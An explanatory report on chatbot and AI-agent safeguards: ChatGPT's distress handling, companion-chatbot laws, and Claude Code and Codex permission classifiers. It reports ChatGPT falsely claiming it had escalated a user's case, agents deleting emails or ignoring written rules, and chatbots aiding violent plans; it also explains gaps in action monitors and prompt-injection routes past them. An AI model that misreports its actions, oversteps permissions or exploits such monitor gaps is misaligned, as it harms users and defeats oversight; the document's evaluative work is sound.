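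Promises about data also depend on the company that makes them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. Its privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts, voice recordings and images in a sale, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A group of state attorneys general has asked the bankruptcy judge to resolve minors' privacy issues before any data is sold, Law360 reports in *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

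### How ChatGPT handles distress

OpenAI has described its safeguards in several posts. The first is training the model to withhold instructions from people who write that they want to hurt themselves, acknowledge their feelings and steer them towards help. Classifiers like those in the filter pipeline also block replies that break these rules, with stricter settings for minors and for people who have not logged in. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admits that the classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they underestimate its severity.

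A single message often isn't enough to tell whether someone is in danger. An ordinary question about a medicine can be alarming if the person wrote an hour earlier that they saw no future. OpenAI therefore trains the model to interpret a request in light of the whole conversation. Since May 2026, ChatGPT can also take into account signs of danger from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a separate model writes short factual notes about these signs, called safety summaries. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern.

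ChatGPT can also route a sensitive conversation that begins on another model to one that OpenAI considers safer. When a user expresses suicidal intent, the model refers them to a crisis line (988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom) or, elsewhere, to a directory of helplines. During very long sessions, ChatGPT suggests taking a break. OpenAI does not report in any of its posts on these reminders whether people then stop.

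Adults can also choose someone for ChatGPT to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour.
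4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in. It includes no part of the chat.

The human review is there because such cases are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise about seven false alarms for each correct one. Automatic messages to relatives would therefore frighten many families needlessly, and users might stop being open with the chatbot or remove their contact. But the review takes time, and the feature doesn't help people who never set it up.

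OpenAI handles threats to others separately. Staff can ban the account and may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

### Why long conversations are harder

ChatGPT may give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2025 and said it happens because parts of the model's safety training degrade as a conversation grows. It did not explain the mechanism.

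Part of the explanation is probably that a language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own earlier replies. After hundreds of messages in which the model has played along with a story or agreed with the user, the conversation strongly influences its next reply, and this influence competes with habits learned in training. If that training used mostly short exchanges, the habits will be weakest in long conversations. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, can add to the problem.

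Long conversations would be riskier even if the model's replies didn't become less safe over time, because they give the model more chances to fail. If 99.9% of replies are safe and errors are independent, a conversation with 500 replies has a 39% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. People in distress may be more likely than others to have long conversations, so an average over all chats can understate the risk to them.

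### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI published its most detailed results in October 2025, after it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that responses that did not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines fell by 65% to 80%. Psychiatrists and psychologists also judged whether more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations were desirable, and compared the new model with older ones.

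| Subject | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Answers following the guidelines in automated tests, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Estimated fall in poor answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

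The clinicians' results are less impressive than the headline claim, but the two are not directly comparable because the clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. That August version may have been weaker than earlier models. In slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), CCDH reports finding harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's answers to its prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, against 43% for the previous model. CCDH used its own definition of harm, so its results don't refute OpenAI's figures, but they suggest that gains over the August version may not be gains over every earlier model.

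The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers, so for roughly one answer in four, they disagreed about whether the chatbot had done well. If two people each marked half the answers undesirable at random, they would agree 50% of the time. On that assumption, the clinicians were about halfway between chance and full agreement. The model's 92% score in the automated test means it nearly always followed OpenAI's guidelines on those cases, but experts could still dispute many of the answers.

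OpenAI chose the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the scores don't describe everyday use. For real use, OpenAI gives only relative changes without the starting rate, so a 65% fall in poor answers could be a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. It also has no figures on what happened to the users afterwards.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, based on a new set of difficult cases. In May 2026, it reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% and 52% respectively. The company again left out the starting points, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to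 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more because an error in a summary can affect how ChatGPT responds to someone in later conversations.

### Detecting a problem and acting on it

In May 2025 ChatGPT spent weeks persuading Allan Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Adler later ran OpenAI's own safety tools on them, and the tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI therefore could have recognized the pattern with these tools, although this does not prove that it was running them on Brooks's chats at the time.

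When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for internal review at OpenAI. When he doubted this, it claimed that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also raised one itself. Hours later it told him the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot see whether an automatic flag exists.

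Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm, and got a general message about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up.

Even with better detection, helping Brooks would have required a person or part of the product to receive the flag and have the authority to interrupt the conversation. The invented escalation made matters worse by giving him a reason to wait. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and testing whether it describes them honestly. Both measures seem cheap compared with staffing a support team that can handle crises.

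The same distinction is central to the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August (Edwards, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm without intervening. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around the safeguards. Both counts could be accurate, which would mean that the product detected the danger many times and kept responding with a referral that wasn't working.

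Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleges that a chatbot drew him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship and failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, but in May 2025 a judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. In early 2026, the companies agreed to settle her suit and several others, so no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

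Companies also have to decide whom to tell when they flag a user as a possible danger. According to beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, OpenAI staff flagged the account of a user who was later accused of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and the company banned the account but did not alert the police. A lower threshold for calling the police would catch more such cases, but it would also send officers to many people who were writing fiction or venting. Accurate flags therefore matter much more for police calls than for showing a user a helpline number.

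### A test of ten chatbots

In November and December 2025, CNN and CCDH tested whether chatbots notice when a teenager seems to be planning violence. They published the results in March 2026. Researchers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected 720 responses across 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of places of worship, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Antena 3's *Investigație CNN* reports that the supposed teenager asked four questions, sounding disturbed at first, then moving on to past attacks and finally to specific targets and weapons.

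Eight of the ten chatbots helped with those last requests more than half the time. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped, and Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of responses. Character.AI was the only one to actively encourage violence, doing so seven times, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*.

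Many of the final questions, such as a request for a map of a school, would be harmless from most people. The warning signs were in the earlier messages, so the test mainly measured whether chatbots connect a request with what came before it, and most of them did this badly.

The test has no harmless conversations for comparison, however, so a chatbot that refused every question about schools, politicians or hunting rifles would have come top, even though nobody would want to use it. The researchers also wrote deliberately obvious warning signs, so the results are weak evidence about subtler cases. Some of the information, such as the address of a politician's office, is easy to find elsewhere. Developers have since replaced many of the models.

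### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a published procedure, including referral to a crisis service, for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

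Washington's HB 2225 takes effect in January 2027 and is stricter in places. Operators must remind adults every three hours, and minors every hour, that the chatbot is not human. Their self-harm procedures must cover eating disorders, the subject on which ChatGPT did worst in CCDH's latest test. The law also bans techniques that manipulate minors into prolonging an emotional relationship with the chatbot.

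SB 243's duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, which gives a company some reason not to find out. A company that estimates ages takes on more duties than one that accepts whatever date of birth a child types in. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A high number could mean the chatbot detects distress well or that it shows the helpline to people who don't need it. The count also leaves out everyone whose distress the chatbot missed.

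## Permission prompts and automated checks for AI agents

A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an AI agent acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account, so it can do damage before the user has read anything. Suppose the hospital technician asks a coding agent to free up space on a server. The agent might delete old log files, as she intended, or the only backup of the staff rota. Developers first relied on the user to catch harmful commands, such as the one deleting the backup, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to give that job to another AI model.

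### Four ways to control an agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, can work under any of four arrangements, which the company compares in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

| Arrangement | Who or what decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The user, who answers a permission prompt | Constant interruptions, which wear down attention |
| Sandbox | Fixed limits on the files and networks the agent can reach | New tasks often need new settings, and many need network access that breaks the isolation |
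| Skip approval | Nobody | No protection beyond the model's own training |
| Automated check | A classifier that reads proposed actions | The classifier makes mistakes |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much an agent does alone, regardless of how capable it is. It describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Permission prompts make the user an approver. Skipping approval makes the user an observer, and an automated check has much the same effect, since it involves the user only when something goes wrong.

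A model can ignore a rule in its instructions, so the product also needs a control outside the model that can stop the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes a user report that Claude Code saved changes to a project's history despite a written rule against it.

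### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many permission prompts. It is a form of overreliance, but it doesn't require the user to trust the agent more than before. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work.

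Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On its own, this figure is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user might approve 97% of them too. Anthropic compares the 3% of prompts that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject when Claude presents one for the whole task. People evidently read the plans, which are easier to understand than a line of code and come when the user is still thinking about the goal. But they may reject many plans simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

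Users also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover any script in a language such as Python, which amounts to approving nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with the word "python". Switching prompts off is what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse, and it means a strict default can leave some users with no check at all.

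### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview, in a post called Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It is aimed mainly at two kinds of error. An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what a command will affect. Each proposed action passes through up to five steps:

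1. **Allow rules.** Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, and so do actions the user has approved in advance. Auto mode sets aside advance approvals that are broad enough to let any code run.
2. **Free edits inside the project.** Claude can write and edit files in the project folder without a check, because developers can review and undo these edits with version control, software that records every change.
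3. **A fast first check.** Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. It answers only yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. **A slower second check.** If the first check flags the action, the same model looks at the same evidence again and reasons before deciding. This follows the logic of staged filters in chat products.
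5. **A block, and eventually a person.** Claude receives the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer route. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval. If Claude Code is running without a user present, it stops.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve something it should block. It removes the results because they may contain prompt injections, which are instructions that someone other than the user planted in a file or web page. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and results made the classifier miss more overeager actions. Showing it only the commands produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users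 had plainly asked for.

Because of this restriction, if an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

A separate prompt-injection screen scans web pages, files and command results before the agent reads them. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place. An attacker has to either get past the screen or persuade the agent despite the warning, and then get the agent to propose a command that the classifier accepts as what the user wants. The classifier also checks tasks that one agent hands to another, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first one's request as coming from the user.

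In the technician's case, the classifier should let the agent delete temporary files it made but stop it from deleting the backup, because she asked for space without mentioning the backup and could not undo the loss. In a similar example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete the shared copies on a remote server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

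### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, used to measure false positives; 52 real overeager actions; and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
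| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check cut wrongly blocked actions from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through. A wrong block does little harm because Claude usually finds another way to do the task, whereas an overeager action that gets through may be irreversible. One could therefore argue that Anthropic accepted too many misses to avoid a minor nuisance. Anthropic would presumably reply that 850 wrong blocks in 10,000 would often trigger the return to manual approval, and users would go back to skipping the checks.

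The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged. They leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every action its testers presented when the instruction for it was in the user's message. Auto mode gives the user's words great weight by design, so it offers limited protection to a user who unknowingly asks for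 something harmful.

Independent testers got much worse results on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the risk or the possible extent of the damage was not. They then judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Part of the reason was that the classifier never sees edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. An agent that lacks the usual command for deleting something can sometimes get the same effect by editing a file.

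The classifier also performed badly on the 160 actions it did judge. It caught 29.7% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it didn't distinguish between the two on these tasks. Ji and colleagues say that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they designed the tasks to be ambiguous and most ordinary work isn't. The gap in coverage is a more general problem. Restoring a file through version control doesn't reverse what a program did after reading the altered version.

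### People and the classifier on the same commands

In its March post, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In August 2026 it published evidence on how carefully people review actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

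The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so adding a routine permission prompt to auto mode would have made almost no difference.

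Early in a session, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session. This fits well with Bainbridge's account of operators who cannot keep watching a screen where little happens. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were faster and less careful from the start, that would explain part of the decline.

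Ordinary users of Claude Code reject about 3% of all prompts, which provides a baseline for judging whether prompts help people tell good commands from bad. Testers who rejected 17% of dangerous commands were probably telling them apart to some extent, but a rate of 5% is close to what a person would get by rejecting commands almost at random. This comparison is rough because the 3% comes from different people in a different setting.

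There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% rate applies to developers at work. Anthropic ran the study, and the result supported a change the company wanted to make. The testers had no stake in the code and lost nothing if a database in a test environment was deleted. A developer has more reason to stop a command that would erase a month of her own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Even if a real stake tripled the rate, people would block about 41%, less than half of what auto mode blocked.

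The choice of commands matters more, because the commands were clearly dangerous and a classifier with a list of dangerous patterns should do well on those. People have an advantage in judging whether they intended an ordinary command, because they know their own intentions. Auto mode was weakest on this kind of case in Ji and colleagues' test. Nobody has run the same comparison on ambiguous commands with developers working on their own projects.

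### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

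These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. For example, if the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, it would have found serious harm in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when he works on live infrastructure so that he can verify each step by hand. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions even when users are careful. A fair comparison of the modes would assign them at random to similar tasks.

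### Tests of prompt injection

An attacker who plants instructions in a web page is harder to guard against than an overeager agent, because the attacker can keep rewording them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer, 5.83% of attempts worked.

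This result is weaker evidence about the classifier than it seems. Only 0.09% of attacks worked against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Automated review made a clearer difference in Codex, where it cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The test also excluded the safeguards built into both companies' own browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

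Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier and never saw the rest. Across both sets, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improved version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, which suggests that the improvements generalized beyond the attacks Anthropic saw.

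Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He describes a package whose documentation tells the agent to fetch files with a second tool before running the tests. If the second tool steals data, the agent's command still looks like a normal part of the job. Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* describes a security researcher's report that a malicious web page got past auto mode. The report was based on a small sample, and nobody had confirmed the result.

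### Do experienced users calibrate their trust?

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code from before auto mode existed. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch between Claude starting work and stopping), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

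Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Lee and See's terms, this could be trust with specificity, because the user generally relies on the agent but stops relying on it at the right moment. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says, however, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The increase is large in relative terms, but they still don't interrupt about 91% of turns.

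The figures cannot show whether users' trust is calibrated, because they don't include how often Claude was wrong. Users with calibrated trust would interrupt mostly when the agent was making a mistake. Anthropic did collect reasons for the interruptions. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, as attentive supervisors should. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The last two reasons are weak evidence of whether anyone was watching for danger.

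There are other explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings pushed beginners towards approving every action. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions. Users who no longer see prompts can't correct the agent by rejecting one, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections.

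Interrupting an agent works only if the mistake unfolds slowly or the user can undo it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a backup in far less time. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, so interruption may be adequate for the great majority of actions, but something has to stop the irreversible ones beforehand.

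Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed trust the agent more in some tasks than in others, depending on how serious a mistake would be. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own code but reviews what Claude writes about a colleague's work before it goes out. Anthropic chose these customers, so they are hardly typical.

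Anthropic concludes from its study that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, since this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The later experiment with 1,053 testers supports that advice for routine prompts. A prompt that appears once a week, before an irreversible step, may still be useful.

### Codex, Lockdown Mode and risk labels

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. In its standard mode, Codex works in a sandbox where it can edit files in an approved folder and run commands within fixed limits, without network access. When it asks to cross those limits, a separate Codex agent decides whether to allow it. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The main agent found a safer way to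 continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, compared with the 720 interruptions that manual approval would have required.

OpenAI's reviewer approves 99.1% of requests, more than the 97% that Anthropic treats as a sign that people are clicking reflexively. To tell a good reviewer from a careless one, we therefore need to know which requests it refuses, not just how many it approves. On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The refusal rate for injected actions fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI considered many of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

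Auto-review also differs from auto mode in what it can read. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer normally sees the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier cannot, but it is also exposed to any malicious instructions in those results. Codex interrupts the turn after three consecutive denials, or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI has published the reviewer's policy and code, whereas *Ajar* had to examine auto mode from inside Claude Code because Anthropic has not released its source.

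Auto-review doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox, and auto mode's classifier doesn't check edits inside the project. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode switches risky features off instead of judging each action. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so an attacker can't use a live request to carry data out. It also disables Agent Mode, file downloads and live connections to other services. Because these limits are fixed, they don't depend on a model detecting an attack. The user gives up much of what makes an agent useful, and OpenAI says most people don't need the setting. OpenAI first offered it to organizations and began extending it to personal accounts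 in June 2026.

OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels let users decide whether to turn on a riskier feature. One appears on the settings screen where a developer gives Codex access to the internet, with an explanation of what changes and when the access is appropriate. Such a label could help people see that one feature is riskier than another, but not which of the agent's actions are dangerous. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it considers the risk sufficiently reduced, so users also have to trust OpenAI's judgement of the risk.

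### Auto mode outside coding

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators will get an email before their default changes. Many of the people affected do not write software, but the safety data Anthropic published with the August decision covers only Claude Code.

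The best evidence on such users comes from Yan, who asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the task required. One group reviewed every action, a second reviewed only those that a model did not clear automatically, and a third wrote its own rules in advance.

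| Arrangement | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Model reviews first | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People who wrote rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", which postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the excess actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. They may have felt that having a rule protected them enough, but the experiment can't show why they approved more. All three groups felt about equally in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

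The people who approved every action did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They faced only 18 prompts, and each described the consequence in plain language instead of showing a command. The excess actions were also more ordinary, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. These differences make it impossible to tell which feature helped, but developers could provide both short sessions and readable prompts.

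In the second group, the model flagged all seven excess actions, and participants approved 46.1% of them. Auto mode normally avoids this problem by blocking the risky action and letting Claude look for another route. However, Yan's model also flagged three actions that the task required. Blocking all ten would have stopped the excess actions but forced users to step in to finish the day's work.

### When one developer supplies both the agent and the check

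Auto mode has a structural weakness because Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier. At launch, the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, which users could also choose as their agent. A model that wrongly predicts what a command will do when proposing it may make the same error when checking it. Overlapping filters in chat products share this weakness.

Anthropic's design reduces this risk to some extent. The classifier has a different task from the agent and doesn't see the agent's arguments, so it can avoid repeating errors that came from them. OpenAI makes a similar case for a separate reviewer, since an agent trained to finish tasks may treat a permission boundary as an obstacle. However, giving a reviewer different instructions doesn't give it knowledge that its underlying model lacks.

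Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and Anthropic says that auto mode users in its Teams and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more proposed changes to code. Anthropic designed the main safety comparison and hired the outside testers, which is a reason to give extra weight to Ji and colleagues' less flattering results. But it could still be right about how badly constant prompts work, so its self-interest isn't a reason to return to them.

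Customers can add checks that catch what the model misses. Engineers at Nuro use fixed rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, regardless of the classifier's decision. Gusto sends its agents' requests to outside tools through a separate layer that limits what the agents can access. Willison would go further and keep agents away from any data or tools they could use to do harm. For the hospital technician, that would mean keeping a copy of the backup on a machine the agent cannot reach.

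## How product safeguards are tested

The error rate a developer reports for a safeguard depends heavily on how the developer tested it. Tests on prepared questions happen before release, when a failure has not yet hurt anyone, but they resemble everyday use least. Tests on real traffic give a better estimate of how often failures occur, but some of those failures may already have caused harm.

### Fixed test sets

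A fixed test set is a list of prompts or conversations that a developer gives to each new model. OpenAI uses one called Production Benchmarks, modelled on difficult conversations from real use. Because recent models were getting nearly perfect scores on an older set, OpenAI built this one around cases that its existing models handled badly. The score is the share of responses that OpenAI's safety rules allow.

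A fixed set of test cases is useful for comparing models because every model faces the same cases. It cannot measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, as OpenAI warns. It also somewhat favours new models, because developers chose the cases that older models failed on, so the set may miss new kinds of mistakes.

Fixed sets can also be small. In OpenAI's August 2026 results for hateful content, one version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 100%, the next version scored 96.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.2%. These scores are consistent with a set of 57 conversations, which would mean the models differ by one or two answers. When OpenAI compared Sol with the previous ChatGPT model, it found statistically significant differences only for gore and sexual content.

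### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testers, often called red teams, try to break a safeguard and change their approach when an attempt fails. Many of the attackers are now AI models. In one test of Astra, OpenAI generated half the attacks with an attacker model it had not used in training, to check whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks. In another, the attacker read each of Astra's answers before writing its next message, and Astra passed only if every attempt failed.

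The number of attempts makes a large difference to the result. The testing company Gray Swan ran 1,810 prompt-injection attacks for OpenAI. It estimated that an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If all scenarios were equally hard and the tries independent, Astra's figure would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per try:

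- 1 − (1 − 0.0059)¹⁵ ≈ 0.085.

A developer could describe the same result as blocking 99.4% of attacks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time against models released up to July 2025. Astra's result suggests progress since then, although the tests differ.

Testing can prove that a safeguard has a weakness, but not that it has none. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). That limit applies only to attacks like the ones they tried.

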